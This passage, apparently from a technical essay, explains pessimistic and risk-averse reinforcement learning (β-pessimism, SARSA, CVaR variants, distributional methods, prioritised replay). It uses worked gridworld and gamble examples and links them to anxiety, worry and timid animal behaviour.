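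With β at 0.5, the agent turns down the reward two steps from the trap, because the reward of 2 is less than the expected loss of 2.5. With β at 0.9, it turns down every reward of 2 within 15 steps of the trap. These refusals are over-avoidance, because if the agent had gone in, it would have collected the reward and left by the nearest door.

The foxes that stopped digging lacked evidence that could have corrected them. This agent's values would stay the same even if it left the corridor safely a thousand times, because β is fixed rather than learned.

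### Expecting the worst from the world

Gaskett wanted a compromise between Q-learning and a much more pessimistic method. Heger, whose worst-case criterion came up earlier, had turned that criterion into a learning rule in 1994:

Q̂(s, a) ← min[Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

The estimate Q̂ can fall but never rise, so one bad result can permanently lower an action's estimate. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tried this rule in a simulated world with a cliff and unpredictable moves. The agent was so pessimistic that it never reached the goal, and Gaskett concluded that such caution could do more harm than good. An agent with β set to 0.5 was about as pessimistic but sometimes reached the goal.

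In the corridor, an agent with β at 1 differs from Heger's worst-case agent, although García and Fernández treat the two methods as equivalent. Heger's method assumes the worst outcome of each action, but it also assumes that the agent will choose its actions well. If the doors always work, Heger's agent is no more fearful than a Q-learner, whereas an agent with β at 1 fears the whole corridor. If the doors occasionally jammed and let the agent slide a step further, Heger's agent would eventually value every state at −10, however rare the jams were.

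### Simulated anxiety

Zorowitz and colleagues first tried the pessimistic rule on an open grid, with a reward of 10 on one square and a harm of 10 on another. With β at 0, even the squares next to the harm had positive values, because the agent could still move from there to the reward. With β at 0.5, negative values spread from the harm and the agent took a detour around it, and at 1 they spread further and the detour grew.

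The researchers compare these results to three symptoms of anxiety disorders: exaggerated judgements of threat, generalisation of fear and persistent avoidance. Here fear generalises to whatever comes before the danger, even if the two look nothing alike, whereas a rat generalises its fear to similar tones.

They also simulated a gambling task in which people earn money by pumping up a virtual balloon and lose it if the balloon bursts. In earlier studies, more anxious people had stopped sooner, and pessimism can produce the same pattern. Suppose the first three pumps are safe and earn 1 each, and the fourth always bursts the balloon. An agent with β at 0 stops after three pumps. With β at 0.5, it stops after two, because it predicts that a third pump would earn 1 but lead to a 50% chance of pumping a fourth time and losing 3, which is an expected loss of 1.5. With β at 0.9, it stops after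 one.

The model implies that anxiety should matter only when there are later choices to make. Zorowitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people collected points while a virtual predator approached. More anxious people fled earlier than others from slow predators, which left time for further decisions, but not from fast ones, which attacked at once. This is better evidence for the model than the balloon result, since a general dislike of losses could also make people stop pumping early.

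Pessimism may also explain why people avoid plans that start with a large loss, even if a larger gain follows. An existing explanation, aversive pruning, is that they stop thinking about a plan when they reach the loss. The pessimistic agent considers the whole plan but expects to miss the gain. Suppose a plan costs 70 and then offers a choice between gaining 140 and losing 20. Choosing the gain makes the plan worth 70, but with β at 0.5 the agent values it at −70 + 60 = −10. If the gain rose to 200, the agent would value the plan at 20 and might accept it, while someone who had stopped thinking at the loss would not notice the change. Zorowitz and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind to separate the two explanations.

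### From anxiety to depression

Almost half of people who have ever been diagnosed with depression have also been diagnosed with an anxiety disorder, and the anxiety often comes first. One theory is that anxious people avoid so much that they miss rewards, come to believe rewards are out of reach and give up. Zorowitz and colleagues simulated this on a grid with β set to 0.4. Over several rounds of calculation, negative values spread across the grid until the agent expected no reward and stopped moving.

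However, the simulation recalculated the value of every square from a known map, so the values did not depend on where the agent went. It shows that pessimism can remove the expectation of reward, but it does not test whether avoidance causes that expectation to disappear.

The same model may explain why anxiety can outlast its cause. A model-free agent keeps the values it learned while pessimistic, even after β falls to 0. If it values entering the state next to the trap at −5 and has a learning rate of 0.2, each visit removes a fifth of the remaining fear, and the value takes ten visits to reach about −0.5. An agent that has been avoiding the state may take a long time to make ten visits. Similarly, a patient who has learned in therapy to trust their own judgement might still need practice in the situations they fear.

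### Doubting oneself or the world

All of these results come from simulations. Zorowitz and colleagues compared them with published findings but ran no experiment on people, and other models can produce similar behaviour. Muñiz Jiménez, Mijangos and Bouzas (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Anxiety*, simulated agents that crossed a grid beside a cliff without full control of their moves. Greater sensitivity to punishment affected the agents' planning more than faster learning from punishment did, and the researchers link this sensitivity to avoidance, overestimated threats and generalisation.

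In principle, an experimenter could distinguish sensitivity to punishment from pessimism by how quickly fear fades with distance. Suppose an agent in the corridor makes the wrong choice 10% of the time and knows it. Its values one, two and three steps from the trap are −1, −0.1 and −0.01. If it felt every punishment five times as strongly, they would be −5, −0.5 and −0.05. If it were instead pessimistic, with β at 0.5, its value one step from the trap would still be −1, but its value three steps away would be −0.25, 25 times the original.

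Zorowitz and colleagues also suggest testing the model with people's preference for choice. People tend to prefer an option that leads to a further choice, even when the extra choice brings no benefit, perhaps because they expect to pick the better alternative. Suppose someone estimates the values of the two alternatives as 0.3 and −0.3. Having the choice is worth 0.3 to them if β is 0 and nothing if β is 0.5. If β is higher, they would prefer not to choose. The model predicts that anxious people will value choice less, but the researchers had no data on this.

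Clinical theories have long connected anxiety with feeling a lack of control, though they disagree about the source of that feeling. The psychologist Albert Bandura emphasised self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do what a situation requires. Theories of learned helplessness instead emphasise the belief that nothing a person does will make a difference. In the corridor, a person with low self-efficacy expects to walk past the door, and a helpless person expects to find it locked. Zorowitz and colleagues point out that both beliefs can spread fear in much the same way but may need different treatment. Someone who distrusts their own choices might welcome a companion who promises to lead them out, but a companion would be of little use to someone who expects the door to be locked.

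A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Two Types of Pessimism in Anxiety* (2026), tried to measure these beliefs separately. Online volunteers made two-stage decisions and answered questionnaires about how they approach problems and how much control they feel they have. A model with one parameter for each kind of pessimism gave preliminary evidence that the two are distinct. But the pattern did not appear in a fuller model that also included learning from trial to trial, probably because changes in one parameter could offset changes in another. *Anxiety involves altered planning* (2025), a short survey, likewise argues that clinicians had suggested such a change in planning without showing how it works.

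There is better evidence that anxious people underrate themselves in general. Sucharit Katyal, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, told PsyPost that people with mild symptoms of anxiety and depression can have unreasonably little faith in their abilities even when they perform as well as others. The model assumes a more specific doubt, about avoiding danger in the future. That doubt would not explain every case of early avoidance, because an agent without it may also avoid danger early if it gives extra weight to its worst outcomes, as in CVaR, or plans for the worst of several possible worlds.

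### When the mistakes are real

An agent that makes mistakes should plan for them. A robot's wheels may slip, a learner that explores will sometimes move at random, and another system may take control. Ordinary Q-learning does not account for any of these possibilities.

Researchers often illustrate the problem with the cliff-walking task. An agent must cross a grid from one corner to the next, with a cliff along the edge between them. Each move gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. If one move in ten is random, a Q-learner learns the shortest route, right along the edge, and keeps falling off.

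A related method called SARSA learns a longer and safer route. Its name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the sequence it learns from:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is random. SARSA therefore learns the value of the policy the agent follows, including its errors, and squares beside the cliff get low values because the agent sometimes steps from them over the edge.

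With four directions to choose from, a random move beside the cliff is fatal a quarter of the time, so 2.5% of all moves there end in a fall. Over ten such moves, the chance of a fall is about 22%, and the agent loses more than 20 points on average. Walking two rows further from the edge takes only four extra moves, so SARSA's caution is correct while the agent explores. If exploration stopped and the agent kept the longer route, it would lose four points per crossing for no benefit. If exploration instead decreases gradually while the agent keeps learning, both methods end up with the shortest route.

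This kind of doubt can be modest in the corridor. An agent that picks one of its two actions at random 10% of the time makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, so SARSA would give it roughly the values in the table for a β of 0.05. It would accept a reward of 2 right beside the trap, because its expected loss there is 0.5. An agent that made the wrong choice more than 20% of the time would be right to refuse it.

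### Matching doubt to the error rate

SARSA can account only for the kinds of mistakes made during training. In *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) wanted agents to prepare for rare failures and attacks they had never experienced, such as one on a power grid. They used essentially the same rule as Gaskett but set the weight to the probability that an attacker would take control at the next step and choose the worst action.

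The agents trained for 100,000 episodes without attacks and were then attacked with a probability of between 0.1% and 20% per state. On the cliff task, which has few possible routes, the new methods compared well overall but were sometimes no better than SARSA. They had a clearer advantage on a grid with puddles, where two agents jointly steered one robot and had more routes to choose from. Even when the agents planned for an attack probability of only 0.1%, they found a route that was as short as the Q-learner's but safer, because it stayed further from the puddles.

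The weight did not have to be exact. When Klima and colleagues trained agents to expect attacks 10% of the time and then varied the true rate, the new methods still beat the alternatives in most cases. But the researchers claim only that their methods tolerate small errors, and a β of 0.5 is a large error for an agent that hardly ever fails.

Assuming the worst action makes sense against an attacker but overstates the danger of most accidents. If a robot moves in a random direction 10% of the time and only one direction in four is dangerous, the right weight on the worst action is about 0.025. Klima and colleagues give a more general formula, which averages over everything that might take control, using the probability that each does and the actions it would choose. For example, a robot whose supervisor sometimes takes over should plan for what the supervisor is likely to do, which may be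 safer than the robot's own choice.

An engineer can estimate the error rate by recording how often a robot's movements differ from its commands. If 20 movements in 1,000 go wrong, the rate is about 2%, and it should fall if the robot becomes more reliable. Klima and colleagues proved that the agent's values converge to those of ordinary Q-learning as the weight approaches zero. The robot can collect evidence of its error rate in a safe place, but wheels that grip a laboratory floor may slip on gravel, so the engineer should test the robot on the same kind of ground it will meet near a real drop.

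## Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

An agent can fully trust its own later choices and still turn down a bet with a positive average payoff because it dislikes risk. For example, a gamble with a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100 returns 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, so an ordinary Q-learner that knows the odds will take it. Many people would refuse, and so would an engineer if losing 100 meant wrecking the robot. Researchers have modelled this reluctance by penalising variable outcomes, by making the agent learn faster from bad surprises than from good ones, and by averaging over only the worst outcomes.

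### Penalising variance

The variance of a gamble is the average squared distance of its outcomes from their mean. An agent that penalises variance maximises

E[G] − w Var(G)

where the weight w sets how much the agent dislikes variability in its return, G. The gamble above has a variance of about 575. With w at 0.01, it scores 4.5 − 5.7 = −1.2, so the agent refuses it.

Mahajan and Seymour point out that this penalty applies to uncertainty about gains as much as to uncertainty about losses. Suppose someone offers the agent a free lottery ticket with a 5% chance of winning 110. The ticket has the same variance as the gamble, so it scores 5.5 − 5.7 = −0.2, and the agent rejects it even though it can't lose anything by taking it.

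Another fault is that the penalty depends on the units of reward, as *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) mentions. With w at 0.005, the original gamble scores about 1.6 and the agent accepts it. If the engineer then records rewards in units a tenth the size, the mean grows tenfold but the variance grows a hundredfold. The same gamble now scores about −242, so the agent refuses it unless someone changes w.

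### Learning more from bad surprises

Engineers have also proposed leaving the rewards alone and changing how the agent learns from them. The agent has one learning rate for good surprises and another for bad ones:

V ← V + η₊δ if δ is positive

V ← V + η₋δ if δ is negative

If η₋ is larger than η₊, the agent undervalues options with unpredictable payoffs. Suppose an option pays 0 or 40 with equal probability, and η₋ is three times η₊. If the agent valued it at 20, the true average, each bad surprise would lower that value three times as much as a good one raised it. The value settles at about 10, where a good surprise of 30 raises it as much as a bad surprise of 10 lowers it. An option that always pays 20 keeps its value of 20 because it never surprises the agent. With the same learning rates, the agent values the gamble at −5 and the free ticket at 1.9, so it keeps the ticket.

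In *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*, Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012) looked for this asymmetry in 16 people playing on-screen slot machines. One machine always paid 20 cents, and another paid either nothing or 40 cents with equal probability. Nobody told the players the odds, so they had to learn them by playing. Most came to prefer the sure 20 cents, though a few preferred the risky machine.

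An ordinary learner could show the same preference through the hot-stove effect, because it stops playing the risky machine after a run of bad luck. To reduce this effect, the researchers included trials on which only one machine was available, so every player kept gathering evidence about the risky one. Economists would also explain the preference by saying that 40 cents is less than twice as attractive as 20. But a model with two learning rates predicted the choices of 15 of the 16 players better than a model based on that explanation.

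Players with a bigger gap between their learning rates avoided risk more. The correlation was 0.90, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers estimated the learning rates from the same choices. Brain scans gave more independent support. The researchers estimated how much each player valued each machine from activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that responds to prediction errors. These estimates varied with the players' willingness to take the risk. Nobody could lose money on any machine, so the experiment shows how people learn from disappointment and may not apply to harm.

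### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, deals with harm more directly. It is the average outcome within the worst fraction ζ (zeta) of possibilities, and a smaller ζ means more risk aversion. With ζ at 0.5, the worst half of the gamble consists of the 5% chance of losing 100 and a 45% chance of gaining 10, so

CVaR = (0.05 × (−100) + 0.45 × 10) / 0.5 = −1

With ζ at 0.1, CVaR counts only a 5% chance of the gain against the loss, so it is −45. For any ζ of at least 0.05, CVaR equals 10 − 5.5/ζ, so the agent accepts the gamble only if ζ is above 0.55. With ζ at 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as ζ approaches 0, it approaches the worst possible outcome.

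CVaR can also be understood as exaggerating the probability of bad outcomes. It multiplies the probability of the worst outcomes by 1/ζ and lowers the probability of the best ones by the same total amount. With ζ at 0.1, the 5% chance of losing 100 counts as 50%, which again gives an average of −45.

The table compares the three approaches on the gamble and the free ticket.

| Rule | Gamble (5% lose 100, 95% gain 10) | Free ticket (5% win 110, 95% nothing) |
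|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Variance penalty, w = 0.01 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Bad surprises count three times as much | −5.0 | 1.9 |
| CVaR, ζ = 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| CVaR, ζ = 0.1 | −45.0 | 0 |

CVaR never makes the free ticket look harmful, but it can make it look worthless. With ζ at 0.5, an agent considers only the worst half of outcomes, which excludes the win, so it wouldn't pay even 1 for a ticket worth 5.5 on average.

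The right ζ depends on whether the agent can recover from a loss. An agent that could play the gamble 100 times and absorb the losses would win 450 on average, with about a 3% chance of ending up behind, so refusing would be over-avoidance. If a single loss would destroy the agent, it would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 100 plays, and the plain average would be a poor guide to whether it should play.

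### Risk over many steps

These 100 plays also show that a risk can look very different as part of a series. Gagne and Dayan distinguish three ways of applying CVaR to a series of steps. A precommitted agent applies it once, at the start, to the total return. A nested agent applies it at every step, to a future that it has already valued with CVaR:

precommitted: CVaR[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

nested: CVaR[r₁ + CVaR[r₂ + CVaR[r₃ + …]]]

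An agent using the fixed form considers the whole range of remaining returns, as a precommitted agent does at the start, but repeats this at every step with the same ζ.

Suppose someone offers an agent ten flips of a fair coin. The agent wins or loses 1 on each flip and also receives a payment of 0.3 per flip, so the average total is 3. With ζ at 0.5, a precommitted agent averages the worst half of the possible totals, which gives about +0.5, so it accepts. A nested agent takes the worst half of each flip separately, which is a loss of 0.7 after the payment. It therefore values the ten flips at −7 and refuses. This is the worst possible total, and it occurs only if the agent loses all ten flips, which happens about once in a thousand tries.

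The result also depends on how the designer divides the series. The nested agent would value the flips at −2 if it treated them as five pairs, and at −0.75 if it treated them as two groups of five. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second can therefore be much more timid than one that makes ten, even if both have the same ζ. Asymmetric learning can compound in the same way. An agent that learns three times as fast from bad surprises as from good ones would value each flip at −0.2 and all ten at −2.

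The fixed form has a different problem. Suppose the agent may leave after any flip, and each time it compares leaving with playing all the remaining flips. It accepts the ten flips at the start. After three of them, the worst half of the possible totals for the other seven averages −0.09, so it leaves, whether it has won or lost so far. It gives up an average gain of 2.1 and abandons its plan, which it could have predicted at the start. Gagne and Dayan call such an agent time-inconsistent because it no longer prefers its original plan when the time comes to carry it out.

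### Changing attitudes to risk

A precommitted agent keeps to its plan by changing ζ as it goes. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, an agent with ζ at 0.1 has a 90% chance of receiving 2 and a 10% chance of reaching a fork. At the fork it can take nothing, or accept a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 2. From the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are those in which it reaches the fork, so it plans to take the gamble there, which is worth 0.7 on average.

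An agent using the fixed form makes the same plan. When it reaches the fork, it considers the worst tenth of what can happen from there, which is the loss of 2, so it takes nothing instead of the gamble. The precommitted agent takes the gamble, because the bad luck it was guarding against has already happened and it raises its ζ to 1 at the fork. After good luck, it lowers ζ and becomes more careful.

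A nested agent is also time-consistent, but it can be extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extended the example so that the fork could lead, after further bad luck, to a loss of 5. Reaching that loss takes four events in a row, each with a probability of 10%, so its probability at the start is 1 in 10,000. With ζ at 0.1, the nested agent treats each event as certain. It therefore accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a situation in which it would most likely have gained 2. This is over-avoidance on almost any view of the agent's objective.

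The three forms also behave differently in a small grid world with a lava pit along the bottom. The agent receives 3 for reaching the goal, an exit on the right, loses 2 for leaving on the left and loses 15 for falling into the lava. Any move may knock it downwards, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so. With ζ at 0.18, the precommitted agent always heads for the goal, even from the row just above the lava. The agent using the fixed form sets off for the goal but turns back if it slips down a row, while the nested agent gives up on the goal at the start.

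But a precommitted agent is sometimes more cautious than a nested one. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) considers an agent that has a 5% chance of dying at each step and receives a reward of 1 if it survives to the end. With ζ at 0.1, a nested agent treats the 5% as 50%, so the value of the reward halves with every step. Three steps away, it values the reward at 0.125, although it has an 86% chance of getting it. A precommitted agent values the same reward at 0, because its chance of dying within three steps is 14%, so it dies in all of the worst tenth of possibilities. Mahajan and Seymour cite early results from the balloon-pumping task in which the precommitted form was also more cautious within a single trial.

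A designer therefore can't tell from ζ alone how cautious an agent will be, and the same is true of people. Gagne and Dayan suggest that some extreme caution comes from breaking a problem into many steps and judging each one pessimistically. If so, encouraging someone to consider the whole plan at once should make them less cautious. They propose testing this in future experiments. They have also used CVaR to model worry as a form of planning.

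### Risk aversion in an ordinary experiment

The evidence from people comes from the two-step task, which researchers designed to measure how much people plan ahead, not how risk-averse they are. A person picks one of two pictures and then sees one of two pairs of coloured squares. Each picture leads to one pair 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. The person then picks a square, which may pay out. The probability of a payout drifts slowly over 200 trials, so people have to keep learning.

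Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of 792 people who answered on every trial. Their model stored each payout's average and how uncertain it was, with ζ fitted separately for each person. After a penalty for its extra parameters, this model fitted 40.2% of the people better than one that used only averages. Many of them had a ζ below 0.2, which is strong risk aversion for a game with such small stakes.

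Earlier analyses had attributed this behaviour to other causes. A risk-averse person who has mostly chosen one square knows little about the others, so they stay with it after it has stopped being rewarding. In a simulation, an agent with ζ at 1 switched to the other option on trial 10, while a more risk-averse agent, with ζ at 0.1, switched on trial 13. A researcher who assumed that people care only about averages would conclude that the second agent learned slowly or repeated its choices out of habit. When Gagne and Dayan allowed for risk aversion, they found that risk-averse people learned faster than previously estimated and were less prone to repeating their choices out of habit, although some of the habit remained.

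Staying with a worse option because it is familiar is a mild form of over-avoidance, since it forgoes reward without preventing any real harm. But the evidence for it has limits. Adding risk aversion to the model was not justified for most people, and it improved the average fit only slightly. The measure also combines a dislike of risk with a dislike of not knowing the odds. Gagne and Dayan note that people who were cautious in this task may not be cautious elsewhere. The task is too short to distinguish the precommitted, nested and fixed forms. Because the volunteers were not patients, the study also leaves open whether anxious people are more risk-averse.

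### Timid mice

Dislike of risk is also hard to separate from an expectation of danger. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, ran into this problem when they modelled 26 mice exploring an arena where another team had placed an unfamiliar object. At first, every mouse approached the object cautiously, with its nose forward and its tail behind, ready to flee. Twelve "brave" mice later began to approach confidently, with their tails exposed. They visited often for a while and then lost interest. Five "intermediate" mice also became confident but kept visiting at a steady rate. The nine "timid" mice never approached confidently.

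In Shen and Dayan's model, a mouse weighs its curiosity about the object against the chance that a predator will catch it there. It expects the danger to grow the longer it stays, so it makes short visits and retreats in between. Each safe visit lowers its estimate of the danger. Its curiosity declines with each visit and recovers while it is away. Each mouse has its own initial belief about the danger and its own ζ for nested CVaR.

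The model explains how a mouse can remain timid in a safe arena. A mouse that firmly believes the arena is dangerous makes only brief visits, which provide little evidence about longer ones. Its curiosity runs out before its belief has changed much, and it then visits less often. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. The foxes that stopped digging got stuck in much the same way, but curiosity keeps bringing the mice back. The model predicts that even the most timid mouse would eventually become confident, though perhaps after a very long time.

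Timid mice generally had a lower fitted ζ than brave ones and a stronger initial belief in danger, but for every mouse, Shen and Dayan could offset a change in one with a change in the other. A mouse that has a ζ of 0.2 and believes the risk of an attack is 2% behaves much like a risk-neutral mouse that believes it is 10%, because CVaR at that ζ multiplies the probability of the worst outcome by five. Differences in belief could account for the full range of behaviour equally well with ζ at 1 for every mouse, but differences in ζ alone could not, because some mice seemed to consider short visits safe and long ones dangerous, and a single number can't represent that.

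Mahajan and Seymour cite this study as evidence that ζ and prior beliefs can together describe the range from brave to timid. They can, but the study gives little reason to think the mice differed in their attitude to risk. In a further comparison, nine mice met a familiar object in a new setting, and eight of them behaved like the bravest of the others. Their fitted ζ was higher than that of the brave mice that met an unfamiliar object. If ζ measured a stable temperament, familiarity with the object should not have changed it.

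A longer experiment might distinguish the two explanations, because experience corrects beliefs but leaves risk aversion unchanged. Suppose the true risk of an attack is 1% and the mice have had time to learn this. A merely pessimistic mouse would now act on a risk of 1%, while one with ζ at 0.2 would still act as if the risk were 5%. More safe experience would likewise help a robot with wrong beliefs, but not one with a low ζ.

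The timid mice lost little by being cautious. The object held no reward, so they missed only the chance to learn that. The same behaviour would have been much more harmful if the object had been their only source of food.

### Learning the whole range of outcomes

An ordinary Q-learner can't calculate CVaR, because it stores only the average return for each action. Distributional reinforcement learning replaces that average with a set of numbers, often quantiles, that describe the whole range of returns. The 5% quantile, for example, is the return that the agent falls short of 5% of the time. To learn it, the agent raises its estimate a little whenever the return is higher than the estimate, and lowers it by 19 times as much whenever the return is lower. These changes balance out when higher returns are 19 times as common as lower ones, which happens at the 5% quantile.

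If an agent describes the gamble with 20 numbers, one for each 5% of the possibilities, the lowest is −100 and the other 19 are 10. To find the CVaR with ζ at 0.1, it averages the lowest two and gets −45. It can change ζ at any time without learning anything new. Mahajan and Seymour cite evidence that dopamine neurons also learn a range of outcomes, which makes CVaR a more plausible model of the brain, though CVaR requires more computation than an average.

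The easiest way to use these numbers is to choose the action with the best CVaR at each step, but that is the fixed form, so the agent may abandon its own plans. A precommitted agent needs to know both where it is and how well it has done so far, so engineers usually give it a running total of its rewards. In the standard version of this method, the agent receives no reward until the end, when it receives a penalty for falling short of a target, so it has to work out which of its many actions caused the shortfall.

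Recent methods give the agent feedback earlier. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes one from 2025, return capping, which treats all returns above a threshold as equally good. If the threshold is 10 and the agent earns 6 twice, it receives credit for 6 and then 4. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to provide a reward at every step and proves that learning converges.

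### Throwing away the successes

Many engineers skip the value estimates and train a policy on CVaR directly. The program runs a batch of episodes, picks out the worst fraction ζ and adjusts the policy to do better in those. With 400 episodes and ζ at 0.05, it learns from only 20. Discarding the rest makes learning slow, and Mahajan and Seymour cite a proof that some trade-off between risk sensitivity and learning speed is unavoidable.

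Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the agent may also fail to learn at all. In their Guarded Maze, reaching the target earns 16 points and each step deducts 1, up to a limit of 32. The short route passes a zone where a guard is on duty in 20% of episodes and then deducts 32 points on average. An agent maximizing average return should take the short route, while one with ζ at 0.05 should take a longer route that avoids the guard.

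The standard CVaR method never learned the longer route. At some points in training, the agent took it in as many as half of the episodes, but those episodes went well, so none were among the worst 5% and the method discarded them. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

In most batches, the worst episodes were also identical. The agent had wandered without reaching either the guard or the target, and had lost the maximum 32 points. The method adjusts the policy according to how far each bad episode falls below the cut-off for the worst 5%. When all of them are exactly at the cut-off, it makes no adjustment. Larger batches don't solve this, because the successes still aren't among the worst episodes.

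Greenberg and colleagues proposed a solution with two parts. Training starts with ζ at 1, so that the agent learns from its successes, and gradually lowers ζ to its final value. Meanwhile, the program chooses harsher conditions than usual, such as a guard who is on duty more often. Both parts were necessary in the maze. Without the harsher conditions, the agent learned the short route, and without the gradual change in ζ, it still failed to learn from its successes.

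Harsher training conditions also help with disasters that would otherwise be too rare to show up in training. If one episode in 1,000 ends in disaster, a batch of 400 has about a 67% chance of containing none, and CVaR can't give extra weight to an outcome the agent has never experienced. But the engineer has to be able to control the training conditions and know which ones might be dangerous.

Two more tests showed how blindness to success can produce over-avoidance. In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. The standard CVaR agent kept so far back that its worst 1% of episodes were worse than those of an agent trained on average return. The new method reduced losses in those episodes by 28%. In the other test, the agent had to run enough servers to handle occasional surges in demand. The standard CVaR agent ran eight servers at all times, while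 the new one normally ran five and added more during a surge. The new agent therefore did better in bad conditions and wasted less in ordinary ones.

Engineers have since tried other ways of using the discarded episodes. Luo and Delage combine CVaR with a method that learns quantiles from every episode, and they report that it consistently outperformed the alternatives. They also explain the limits of some earlier solutions, including one that mixes a risk-averse policy with an ordinary one and works mainly when the two would choose the same action in most situations.

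### Results from 2026

Current methods can make agents much safer, but they usually reduce performance. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) compared seven methods on five simulated movement tasks, training each method five times per task. Every movement had a small cost, and rare events had a large one. Some methods limited the average cost, while others gave extra weight to the worst cases. With such costs, a policy can stay within a limit on average cost and still have high-cost accidents.

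Hou and colleagues' method trains five separate predictors of cost and penalizes actions on which the predictors disagree. No rival achieved both a higher average return and a lower CVaR of cost in any task. But the new method matched or beat every rival on both measures in only one of the five tasks. In the others, an engineer would still have to choose between more reward and fewer bad accidents. Hou and colleagues also state that the penalty does not guarantee safety.

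*DiffCVaR* (2026) gives clearer figures on the benefits and drawbacks that caution can have. A simulated robot had to reach a goal among moving obstacles, using safety limits based on CVaR and a learned policy for adjusting how much risk to accept. The tests used more or larger obstacles than in training. The table shows the results with 30 obstacles.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average travel time |
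|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 42.4% | 57.6% | 0% | 5.85 |
| CVaR safety limits alone | 40.4% | 59.6% | 0% | 6.76 |
| CVaR limits with learned adjustment | 88.2% | 7.8% | 4.0% | 16.25 |

In this test, the robot that used CVaR limits alone collided slightly more often than the ordinary learner. The robot that adjusted its risk collided far less often and reached the goal twice as often, but took nearly three times as long. Unlike the other two, it also sometimes failed to arrive in time. With larger obstacles, its collision rate was 3.2%, compared with 50.4% for the ordinary learner, and it took about 2.4 times as long.

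With 30 obstacles, the ordinary learner had about 1.4 collisions for every successful trip, and the cautious robot had fewer than 0.1. For a robot moving among people, that reduction is well worth the slower trips. The extra time would be over-avoidance only if collisions did almost no damage, as might be true of a light robot with rubber bumpers in an empty warehouse.

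## Worry as planning

An agent that gives extra weight to its worst outcomes has to work out what they are and what to do about them. It can do this in advance, while nothing is happening. *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry* (Gagne and Dayan, 2022) uses this idea to explain worry. On this account, a person who lies awake imagining disasters is planning efficiently, given that they care mainly about the worst that could happen.

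### Learning while idle

In a method called Dyna, an agent builds a model of its world from experience and uses the model to simulate steps between the real ones. It updates its Q-values from simulated steps just as it does from real ones. A robot that finds a corridor blocked can work out a new route overnight without driving anywhere.

Brains seem to do something similar. As a rat runs along a path, cells in its hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, become active one after another. When the rat later pauses or rests, the cells repeat the sequence, forwards or backwards, in a fraction of a second. Neuroscientists call this replay. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains during a two-stage task in which the rewards changed, so participants had to combine the new rewards with what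 they already knew. People who showed more replay during breaks were better at revising their plans, and large prediction errors seemed to trigger the replay.

No agent has time to replay everything. A common engineering rule, which Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015, favours the steps with the largest prediction errors. In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed ranking steps by how much replaying them would improve the agent's future return:

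priority = gain × need

Gain is the improvement in how the agent would act in state s after the update:

gain = Σ [π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s)] Q_new(s, a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and the sum runs over all the actions. If an update doesn't change what the agent would do, its gain is zero. Need is the number of times the agent expects to be in the state, with later visits counting for less:

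need = P(in s now) + γP(in s after one step) + γ²P(in s after two steps) + …

When a rat unexpectedly finds food, it has most to learn about the steps that led there, so gain is highest for those steps and replay runs backwards along the path. Before the rat sets off, need is highest for the places just ahead, so replay runs forwards. Recordings from rodents show both patterns. Mattar and Daw's rule specifies which step is best to replay, but it doesn't explain how a brain could find that step, since an agent normally can't know what it will gain from a simulation until it has run it.

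### Planning for a storm

Mahajan and Seymour describe Gagne and Dayan's model of worry as prioritised replay with a CVaR objective. The agent plans to improve the average of the worst fraction ζ of its outcomes. A small calculation shows how this changes what the agent replays.

Suppose a courier has to cross a mountain tomorrow. There is a 95% chance of fine weather, in which the usual route is worth 8 and a shortcut the courier has yet to work out is worth 10. There is a 5% chance of a storm, in which pressing on is worth −28 and sheltering is worth −8. The courier would currently press on in a storm. Thinking about the fine day therefore has a gain of 2, and thinking about the storm has a gain of 20.

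When ζ is 1, the need for each situation equals its probability. When ζ is 0.1, the storm makes up half of the possibilities that count, so the need for it rises from 0.05 to 0.5.

| What the courier could simulate | Priority with ζ = 1 | Priority with ζ = 0.1 | Priority with ζ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine day | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| The storm | 1.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

A courier with ζ = 0.1 simulates the storm first. Pressing on gives −28 and sheltering gives −8, so the courier decides to shelter, which raises the CVaR of the journey from −10 to 0. Simulating the storm again would gain nothing, so the courier turns to the fine day and finds the shortcut, which raises the CVaR to 1. Planning then ends because there is nothing left to work out.

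With ζ at 0.05, fine weather has no priority, so this courier might never work out the shortcut. It would then lose an average of 1.9 per trip, more than the 1.0 gained by preparing for the storm.

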